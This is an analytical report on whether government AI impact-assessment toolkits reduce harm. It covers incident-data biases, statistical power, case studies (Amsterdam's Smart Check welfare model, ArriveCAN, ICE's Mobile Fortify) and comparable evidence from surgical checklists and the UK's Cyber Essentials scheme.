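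Delays in recording incidents also distort trends. One of the incidents added in 2026 was a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Recent years therefore look safer than they will once editors catch up, and a toolkit introduced in 2025 could easily get credit for an apparent drop in incidents that is due to missing entries.

Above all, a researcher would need to know whether the team had completed an assessment. The AIID's standard fields cover the date, the developer, the organization using the system, the people harmed and the system involved, but not any earlier assessment, and news articles seldom mention one. The researcher would have to ask each organization or, in a country such as Canada, look for a published assessment.

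### When better detection looks like failure

Even a complete list of systems and assessments would not be enough if the toolkit changed how many incidents people noticed. Suppose a department has ten incidents a year and detects three of them. It then adopts a toolkit that prevents three incidents and, through weekly checks and a complaints log, raises the share it detects to 80%:

| | Before the toolkit | With the toolkit |
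|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10 | 7 |
| Share detected | 30% | 80% |
| Recorded incidents | 3 | 5.6 |

True incidents have fallen by 30%, but recorded incidents have risen by 87%. With seven true incidents, recorded incidents would fall only if the department detected fewer than 43% of them (3 ÷ 7). Monitoring is a large part of the toolkits, so a rise in recorded incidents just after a department adopts one could well be a good sign.

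Incident records can also make a toolkit look more effective than it is. If managers start punishing teams for incidents, staff may stop reporting the minor ones. If there are still ten true incidents but the detection rate drops from 30% to 15%, the number recorded falls from 3 to 1.5, and a toolkit that prevented nothing appears to have halved incidents.

Automated monitoring alone does not solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

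One remedy is to measure errors in a way the toolkit can't affect. For the benefits chatbot, officers from another department could mark 500 randomly chosen answers before the toolkit is introduced and another 500 a year later, using the same instructions. Their count would include errors that nobody had complained about.

Another is to estimate how many incidents go undetected by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose complaints reveal 20 families who lost money and a check of old files reveals 30, with six families on both lists. The complaints found 6 of the 30 families in the files, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all the affected families, the total is:

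**Estimated total** = 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100 families

The two methods together found only 44 of the cases. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It underestimates the total if some cases are easier than others to find by both methods. That is likely here, because a family that loses a large grant is more likely to complain, and its case is also easier to find in the files. Even rough estimates from before and after a department adopts the toolkit would help it tell whether a rise in recorded incidents reflects better detection or more harm.

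### How many systems a fair test needs

Serious incidents are rare enough that a fair comparison needs a great many systems. Suppose that systems without the toolkit have 2 incidents per 100 systems a year, and that the toolkit halves this to 1. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and no more than a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. Those two requirements supply the figures 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard approximate formula:

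**System-years in each group** = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 + 0.01) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,350

A system-year is one system running for one year. At these rates, the researchers would expect about 47 incidents in the group without the toolkit and about 24 in the group with it.

If the US Defense Department split its 378 reported AI uses into two equal groups, the study would take more than 12 years. By then, most of the systems would have changed greatly. If the department detected only 30% of incidents in both groups, each group would need about 7,840 system-years, and the study would take 41 years.

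The US government's wider AI inventory provides more data. *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (dos Santos and Mosconi, 2026) analysed 1,757 deployments from it. Split into two equal groups, these deployments would reach the target in under three years. But federal rules already require minimum practices for high-impact systems, so the government would struggle to find a large group of risky systems without them.

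Shared suppliers make the problem worse. If 50 offices buy the same chatbot and an update breaks it, the study records 50 incidents that all come from one failure. The formula is for independent incidents, so a study with many shared models would need more systems than the formula gives.

Researchers could make the study more practical by also counting less serious failures, which are more frequent. If the toolkit cut those from 20 to 10 per 100 systems a year, each group would need only about 235 system-years, and the Defense Department could finish the study in 15 months. The department would then have to argue that a toolkit that reduces small failures also reduces large ones. That seems reasonable for errors in benefit rules, since the same mistake can cost one family $50 and another a year's grant. It is less convincing for a leak of every family's records, which may have different causes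 from smaller failures.

### Studies that connect incidents to governance

No published study appears to compare incident rates between similar AI systems with and without a government assessment. Three studies from 2026 partly address this gap by examining incident records alongside information about governance.

The closest study is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). The researchers started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant. They then used software to search the reports and the database's fields for signs that the organizations had met requirements in the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the European data-protection law (GDPR). Words such as "recall" and "shutdown" counted as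 evidence that someone had withdrawn the system.

The results look bleak:

| Evidence in the incident record | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% |
| Continuous monitoring | 9.4% |
| A data-protection impact assessment | 0.4% |

The software also classed 77.1% of incidents as failing the EU Act's requirement to monitor systems after launch. Organizations found 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and 21 of those (87.5%) fully or partly met the EU monitoring requirement, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

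This comparison is largely circular, because the software assessed monitoring partly from how an incident came to light. An incident that an organization found through its own monitoring was therefore very likely to count as monitored. Mumtaz and colleagues raise two other concerns: organizations that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and many incidents that organizations find and fix themselves never reach the AIID.

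The low figure for impact assessments probably reflects what journalists report more than what organizations do. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention that the police completed a data-protection form. Mumtaz and colleagues separate missing evidence from non-compliance in much of their analysis. Of the 219 incidents to which they thought the GDPR applied, they classified 92.2% as having insufficient evidence. But in a later table they describe impact assessments as "absent" in 99.6% of cases, which news reports can't establish. The sample also starts four years before the EU adopted its AI Act, so some of these organizations had no duty to carry out an impact assessment when their systems failed.

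Perfect coding would not have fixed the larger problem, which is that every system in the sample had an incident. Suppose that 77 of 100 incidents involve systems without monitoring. Whether monitoring helps depends on how common it is among all systems, including those that never failed:

| 1,000 systems in use | Incident rate with monitoring | Incident rate without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 500 monitored, 500 not | 23 ÷ 500 = 4.6% | 77 ÷ 500 = 15.4% |
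| 100 monitored, 900 not | 23 ÷ 100 = 23% | 77 ÷ 900 = 8.6% |

Monitored systems look much safer in the first case and much more dangerous in the second, although the 100 incidents are the same. The study is therefore evidence that the public can learn little after an incident, but it can't show that compliance prevents incidents.

dos Santos and Mosconi used the AIID too, together with a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and the federal inventory. Most of the deployments in the inventory reported that an internal review had approved them, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. Approvals went with a greater chance that a system was in operation, and safeguards with a smaller one. The researchers call this pattern "governance theater".

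That reading is plausible, but there are others. Agencies may put more safeguards on their riskiest projects, which also take longer to launch, or a careful team may find a problem and rightly hold its system back. The result covers only whether systems reached operation, not whether they later harmed anyone. Still, it suggests that approval may be a poor measure of compliance, since an approved system may have few real protections.

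Allmendinger and colleagues found the best way so far to link AI incidents to earlier documents. Publicly traded US companies must describe their important risks in regular filings. The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three databases and used language models to sort the incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what the company disclosed before the incident with what it disclosed next.

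In half of those cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so a count based on company filings would miss nearly all of them.

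Disclosing a risk also did not guarantee that a company avoided it. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for 93% of its incidents, most of which were accidents involving driver assistance. Disclosure may still have prevented some accidents, since nobody knows how many Tesla would have had without it. A government department could likewise identify the right risk in a good assessment and still have an incident.

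The method would suit government toolkits well. Canada publishes its assessments, so a researcher could check, for each incident involving a federal system, whether the department had identified that type of risk before launch. If departments had missed most of the risks, the questionnaire would need better questions. If they had identified the risks but rated them low, the scoring would be at fault. If they had rated them high and launched anyway, the safeguards would need examining. However, only about 20 assessments had been published by 2024, so there may be very few incidents to match.

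Such a study would have to guard against vague answers. Almost half of the valid matches in the companies' filings rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. An assessment that lists every conceivable risk would match every incident, and making the documents compulsory can encourage such lists. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research in which companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches, until official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks regardless of how exposed they were.

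### Surveys of organizations

A survey can capture incidents that never make the news and include organizations that had none. Researchers can also ask teams directly whether they completed an assessment. But a simple survey that collects information on governance and incidents at the same time is a poor test of whether one affects the other.

Suppose 200 agencies answer two questions: "Do you have a responsible-AI process?" and "Have you had an AI incident in the past two years?" One hundred have had an incident. Sixty of those set up a process in response, and 20 of the other 100 set one up for unrelated reasons. None of these processes has had time to prevent an incident yet.

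| | Had an incident | No incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a process (80 agencies) | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| No process (120 agencies) | 40 | 80 | 33% |

Because the incidents led agencies to adopt responsible-AI processes, the survey would seem to show that having a process more than doubles the risk of an incident. Asking when each agency started its process, and counting only later incidents, would remove much of this reverse causation.

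Poor recall and weak detection usually both lower the number of incidents reported. Unless an agency keeps an incident log, its answer depends on what the person filling in the form remembers, and that person may have joined only last year. The military components that did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects could hardly give a reliable count of incidents. If the survey does not define "incident", one respondent may include every wrong answer about housing allowances and another only the cases that reached a court.

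Other errors make the toolkits look more effective than they are. The person who answers often runs the governance programme and wants it to look successful. Agencies that are proud of their programmes may be more likely to take part than those that have had an embarrassing failure. As with voluntary toolkits, the agencies that have a process may also have been more careful than the rest to begin with.

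Surveys of financial losses can also mislead because a few huge losses can dominate the average. In a group of 100 companies, a single loss of $50 million adds $500,000 to the average. If the company with that loss has no responsible-AI process, companies with a process may appear to lose far less, even if losses at the other 99 companies are similar with or without one. Reporting the median loss and the number of companies behind each figure would make the comparison fairer.

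Some consultancies and software companies that sponsor surveys on responsible AI sell the practices they ask about, so readers should also check who paid for a survey. A commercial interest can influence which findings a sponsor publishes, though it does not make those findings false. For example, a survey that compares 20 practices with five outcomes tests 100 possible relationships. Even if none of the practices worked, about five relationships would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and a company that sold one of those practices could publicize the result. Publishing the full questionnaire, the response rate and all 100 results would let readers judge the findings for themselves.

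A government could run a much better survey because it can require agencies to answer. It could survey the same agencies every year, define an incident in advance, and record when each system started operating and when its assessment was completed. It could then check a random sample of the answers against complaints and case files. The agencies would still differ in skill and in the risks they take, but the survey would at least show whether the assessment came before the incident.

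## Individual government systems that went through an assessment

Unlike incident totals, a detailed history of one system can show whether officials finished the assessment, whether they judged the risks correctly, what they changed, and whether the change protected anyone. It can therefore show which of the four links between a form and fewer incidents held in that case, but not how often they hold in general. Three systems with good public records had very different outcomes. Amsterdam abandoned a carefully assessed welfare model after a pilot, a Canadian travel app sent thousands of people wrong orders despite an assessment, and US immigration agents used a face-recognition app before officials had finished assessing it.

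### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers did by hand. Applicants under investigation might have to hand over bank statements or accept a home visit, and their payments could arrive late. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by three news organizations, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

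The model scored each application on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and they left out gender and nationality.

The project's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and a security scan. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients, told the city to stop, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers continued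 but removed some of the variables the council had objected to, including age.

In May 2022 the team tested its first model on about eleven months of applications. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. How unfair it looked depended on the measure, as these figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show:

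| Measure for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By these figures, about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in the data were labeled worth investigating. The measures conflict because, when these rates differ, a model generally can't treat the groups equally on every measure at once. City staff had supplied the labels, so some of the difference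 may have come from their own biases.

The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the opposite among the other cases. Afterwards the shares of wrong flags were almost equal for the two groups, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not looked for.

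During the 2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its earlier bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. Lighthouse Reports suggests this was likely because the cut-off score was too low, since more than half of the training cases were worth investigating but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

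The city describes the pilot more favourably. According to its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The evaluation could not establish whether the model discriminated. The journalists' figures also came from the city, which ran their tests on its own data and sent them the totals. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis.

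Its uncertainty about discrimination is understandable in a pilot of this size. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men, or about 22% more women than men. If the model treated the sexes equally, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many women and twice as many men, that probability would drop to about 3%.

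In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

On one reading, the process worked as it should. The city looked for bias, found it, and dropped the model before it could affect the tens of thousands of people on welfare. The pilot did some harm, because people the model flagged were investigated, but it was small and short.

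Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, says Amsterdam "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". The city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and ended up with no usable system. More than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council had recommended stopping the project. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. One of the model's developers complained that this was "a bit like no decision".

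Smart Check is good evidence that a city can detect a flawed system and stop it, but it also shows that a team can follow the recommended steps without getting a fair system. The model was stopped because the pilot revealed its flaws and an official was willing to act on them. After all the assessments and approvals, but before the pilot, the city had stated in the register that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated nearly all groups more equally. A few months of live data undermined both claims. The earlier assessments may still deserve some credit, because a less careful city might not have measured bias during the pilot.

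It is less clear whether stopping the pilot reduced harm, because that depends on how the model compared with the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

Rotterdam used a similar welfare-fraud model and told the journalists it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. When reporters tested it themselves, a non-Dutch mother with money problems was among the profiles with the highest risk scores (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). Rotterdam eventually suspended the system. The contrast between the two cities favours testing, but it is not a controlled comparison, and officials who commission bias tests are probably more cautious in other ways too.

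### ArriveCAN

Travellers entering Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic used ArriveCAN, an app and website, to submit their travel and health information. The system determined whether each person was exempt from a 14-day quarantine. In October 2021 the Public Health Agency of Canada completed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which put the system at Level II on a four-level scale. The agency reasoned that the effects of a mistake would be brief and reversible. For example, if the app failed to recognize someone's proof of vaccination, a border officer would inspect it by hand.

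The border agency released version 3.0 of ArriveCAN on 28 June 2022. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains that when some people with Apple devices selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later, the app never calculated their quarantine exemption and left it at the default value, "false". About 10,200 people who qualified for the exemption then received orders to quarantine, with a threat of fines of up to $5,000.

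Border officers could not notice the error because they worked in a separate program, which made its own calculation and correctly showed these travellers as exempt. The app's value changed only when an officer changed something in that program, and the officers saw nothing to change. Travellers therefore crossed the border with an officer's approval and later received automatic messages telling them to stay at home.

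The border agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version, plus more than 2,700 checks that the update had not broken older functions. The fault affected 0.5% of submissions, too few to stand out in the overall figures, and the agency found it through complaints. The agency says it identified the fault on 14 July and fixed it on 20 July. Travellers got a correction on 26 July.

The commissioner found that the agency had not taken all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. Since at least April, its contact page had included a form for vaccinated travellers who had received quarantine notices, so it evidently knew this could happen. The agency disagreed with the finding and argued that nobody can find every error before a release.

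It is debatable whether the assessment covered the part that failed. The catalogue entry for the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) describes software that scans proofs of vaccination, not the calculation of quarantine exemptions. But in its argument about reversible effects, the health agency referred to ArriveCAN's outputs in general, and the commissioner treated the document as an assessment of the app.

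The assessment was also old by the time of the failure. The Open Government Portal dates its release to 27 October 2021, eight months before version 3.0. Matt Malone told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that it was the only such assessment he knew of, that officials completed it a year and a half after the app's launch, and that they did not repeat it for significant updates, even though the directive requires it.

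The fault is relevant even though it was an ordinary programming error, which some people would not call an AI incident. Canada's questionnaire covers all kinds of automated decisions, and the officers could have missed a machine-learning model's error in the same way.

Here the paperwork existed, but the rating relied on a human check that did not control the messages the app sent. A higher rating might not have helped, because Level III requires a human to make the final decision and the agency could have answered in good faith that an officer already did. A more useful question would have been whether the system could send an order that no officer had approved. The commissioner wanted a design in which nothing adverse happens until an identifiable person takes a "positive action", such as selecting an option or signing a form. With that design, the wrong default value would have had no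 effect until an officer confirmed it.

### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to capture someone's face or fingerprints and search government records for a match. ICE started using the app on 20 May 2025, according to *Mobile Fortify*, its entry in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory. The department classes the app as high-impact, the federal label for AI that requires an impact assessment before deployment.

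The department published that inventory in January 2026, eight months after the launch. The impact assessment, the testing that should come before deployment, the independent review, the fail-safe and the appeal process were all still in progress. In the field for potential impacts, ICE wrote only that it would identify them during the assessment.

Officials had completed a privacy threshold analysis, a shorter document that determines whether a full privacy assessment is necessary. In a coalition letter, the privacy organization EPIC (2025) objected that ICE had not done a full assessment specifically for the app, although one was required according to the analysis. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that officials treated the analysis as sufficient to deploy the app and expand its use.

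Agents used the app heavily in the meantime. Wired's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* cites an estimate of more than 100,000 uses and reports that the app's design does not allow it to identify people reliably in the street. In October 2025, officers in Oregon scanned a detained woman twice and got two different names, both wrong, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* (2026), which relies on a single press report. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion article, reports that agents also used the app throughout a large enforcement campaign in Minnesota in early 2026.

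The OECD's monitor would count an incident even without the Oregon case. *ICE Deploys AI-Powered Facial Recognition App for Field Identification* (OECD, 2025) shows that the monitor's software classified the app's use in the field as a violation of rights, and so as harm that had already happened. Under that classification, the deployment itself was the incident. A researcher who counted only mistaken identities would have one reported case, too few to estimate an error rate.

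The department's inventory shows that agents were using the app before anyone had finished the assessment. It is much less certain that a finished assessment would have prevented the Oregon mistake, since all face recognition produces some false matches. An assessment might have led ICE to require a second form of identification before agents acted on a match, or to set up an appeal process for people it misidentified. But ICE also states in its inventory entry that it did not train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection. Unless that agency shared its results, ICE could have completed every field of the assessment and still known little about how often the app was wrong.

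Joseph Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies a face-recognition app for checking immigration status.

Other systems avoid the requirement because officials decide that it does not apply. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 active uses in the Department of Homeland Security that federal rules presume to be high-impact but that officials had "determined not high-impact", almost as many as the 51 labeled high-impact. One of these 46, ELITE, helps deportation officers extract information from documents such as warrants. The department's reason was that the tool outputs only addresses, which are not the principal basis for any decision. That may be correct, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home, and an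 assessment would be a natural place to consider that risk.

### Changes that followed an assessment

No public case appears to show a government redesigning a system because of its numerical rating. In the closest case, Smart Check, the developers removed variables after the Participation Council objected to them and changed the training data after a bias test, but neither change was made because of a rating.

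This may be partly because a score is a poor guide to what needs changing. A Canadian team can learn from a Level III rating how much oversight it needs, but it learns which variable to delete from a specific objection, such as one to using people's year of birth.

Some redesigns may also leave no public trace. If an Australian agency narrowed a project to lower its ratings, the final form might show only the narrower system and its low ratings.

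### How cases become public

Failures are much more likely than successes to produce a detailed public record. The Canadian commissioner investigated ArriveCAN because someone complained. If a tester had reopened a saved form before the release and noticed the wrong value, the border agency would have corrected the code, and probably nobody outside the agency would have heard about it.

Luck also affects which systems become well documented. Rotterdam's model became one of the best-documented welfare algorithms in Europe because officials accidentally sent reporters key information, as Feathers (2023) recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations, but Amsterdam handed it over immediately, apparently because the city was proud of its precautions. Public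 cases may therefore overrepresent scandals and unusually careful governments relative to ordinary projects.

Publicly known cases can greatly overstate how often assessed systems fail. Suppose 100 systems go through an assessment and 20 later cause an incident. If 10 of those 20 become public, but only 2 of the 80 successes do, readers might conclude that 83% of assessed systems fail, when the true figure is 20%.

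Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the organizations first and then requesting all their assessments. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, filed freedom-of-information requests with ten municipalities for all the impact assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms. This approach includes systems that never made the news, but it still misses projects that were never assessed. A government could do better by using its own records to choose 30 assessed projects at random, including cancelled ones, and publishing the first and last versions of each assessment with the team's explanation of what changed.

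## Evidence on checklists and inspections in medicine, cybersecurity and workplace safety

Researchers have measured whether checklists, certificates and inspections reduce harm in medicine, cybersecurity and workplace safety. Nobody appears to have done the same for a government AI toolkit. The results range from a fall in harm of more than a third to no measurable change. They can't show whether AI toolkits work, but they give some idea of which features of a tool matter.

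### Three large studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization published a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are concrete checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics in the last 60 minutes and whether the sponge count is complete. Everyone in the room also gives their name and role.

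*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The researchers followed one group of patients before introducing the checklist and a different group afterwards, tracking each patient until discharge or for 30 days, whichever came first.

Ontario provided a much larger test when it began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with three months after.

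The third study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015), was a stepped-wedge trial in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. In this design, every unit eventually adopts the measure, but in random order, so the units still waiting serve as a comparison.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
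| Cases before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Cases after | 3,955 | 106,370 | 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

Both falls in the eight-hospital study were statistically significant, and so was the fall in complications in Norway. The fall in deaths in Norway and both changes in Ontario could have been due to chance.

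The checklist may still have had some effect in Ontario. The odds of death fell by 9%, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, the checklist saved about 64 lives in three months (0.0006 × 106,370). But the Ontario result is very hard to reconcile with the eight-hospital study, in which deaths nearly halved.

### Why the surgical results conflict

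One explanation is that Ontario's teams were not really using the checklist. After June 2010, the province's hospitals self-reported using it in at least 98% of operations. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues later watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital covered by the same reporting rule. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the team had done the steps. Teams rarely held the final debrief, but nurses marked it as done. Managers asked nurses to explain any box they left blank, and some nurses believed they could not complete a patient's chart without ticking "yes".

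*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025), a Danish study, compared video of 45 operations with the patients' records. The records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed only 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have done some of the "missing" checks silently. Still, an auditor who relied on the records would have been badly misled, and an audit that counts completed AI assessments has the same weakness.

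Comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with patients whose teams didn't can exaggerate its benefit. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams fully completed it, but 57% higher for patients whose teams skipped it entirely. Skipping the checklist probably didn't cause most of those extra deaths. A team rushing to save a bleeding patient has less time for a checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. Comparing AI projects with complete and incomplete forms could mislead in the same way, since troubled projects may be more likely to have incomplete forms.

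Training may also explain some of the difference. In the eight-hospital study, the lead researchers visited every site, and each hospital had a local investigator in charge and the support of its management. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made a special effort. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach suggests that a mandate may fail where hospitals haven't accepted the idea.

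However, training doesn't guarantee better outcomes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study of 6,935 operations in which hospital staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths did not fall, and wound infections barely changed overall (3.13% to 2.96%), but infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%.

The bowel surgery result suggests that a checklist may help most where there is a lot of harm to prevent. Ontario's operations were relatively safe, since 61% of the patients went home the same day and about a fifth of the operations were on eyes. But low baseline risk is only part of the explanation. Deaths among Ontario's emergency patients fell only from 4.51% to 4.12%, which could also have been due to chance, while complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the four hospitals in richer countries in the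 2009 study.

Neither the 2009 eight-hospital study nor the Ontario study had a comparison group, so other changes could have affected their results. The Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which can miss complications but capture deaths much more reliably. In the eight-hospital study, staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but the teams without an observer were still part of the study.

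Results at two of the eight hospitals show how hard it is to tell what caused the improvement. At one, in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier research had already shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections, so the checklist very likely contributed to the drop. At the other, in a richer country, 94% of patients were already getting all six safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, but so could the extra attention or an unrelated trend.

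The Norwegian trial has the strongest design of the three, but five specialties are too few for chance to balance the groups well. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the cases before the checklist and 55% of the fully compliant cases afterwards. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for this and other differences.

The reported complication rate was 11.5% for operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. This excludes 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of it. Based on the totals, about 15% of those had complications, still well below the 19.9% before the checklist. Partial use may have helped, or something else at the hospitals may have been improving at the same time.

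The surgical safety checklist probably reduces complications when teams actually use it, though perhaps by less than the 2009 figures suggest. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, found that few studies describe how teams complete the checklist or how that relates to its results.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certification scheme that protects organizations against common attacks from the internet. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, malicious software and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization completes a self-assessment, has its board sign it off, and supplies documents for an outside body to review. For Cyber Essentials Plus, outsiders also test the organization's systems. Both certificates last a year.

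The most striking evidence for the Cyber Essentials scheme comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites 2022 data in which certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In a speech the government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister later put the difference at 92% and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

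Insurance claims are a better measure than opinions, and comparing organizations with the same policy removes some differences in cover. But the comparison doesn't prove that certification reduces claims, because organizations choose whether to seek a certificate. Only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held one in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, so those that did could be very different from the rest.

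Suppose the certificate has no effect at all. Careful organizations make a claim in 2% of years and careless ones in 6%. If 90% of certified organizations are careful, but only 40% of the others are, the claim rates would be:

- **Certified:** 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%
- **Uncertified:** 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.4%

Certified organizations would make 45% fewer claims purely because of who chose to join. For self-selection to produce a gap of 80%, the groups would have to differ much more. For example, if careful organizations claimed in 1% of years and careless ones in 10%, and all certified organizations but only half of the others were careful, the gap would be 82%. Self-selection could therefore easily explain a large part of the difference, but explaining all of it would require fairly extreme assumptions.

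The evaluation's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders gives mixed evidence about selection. Asked their main reason for first getting certified, 35% said that government contracts required it, the most common answer. Those organizations may not have been unusually interested in security, although a company that handles government data may still have better security than most. However, certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. If so, the certificate changed little, but the evaluators suspected that respondents were overconfident. About three quarters had also taken security measures beyond the five areas, and these may have prevented some of the claims.

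There is better evidence that the controls themselves work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none when the controls were absent. This makes a real effect on claims more plausible, but the study doesn't show how well certified organizations maintain the controls during the year.

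The minister also said organizations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. In the evaluation, only 8% of users had noticed a fall in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

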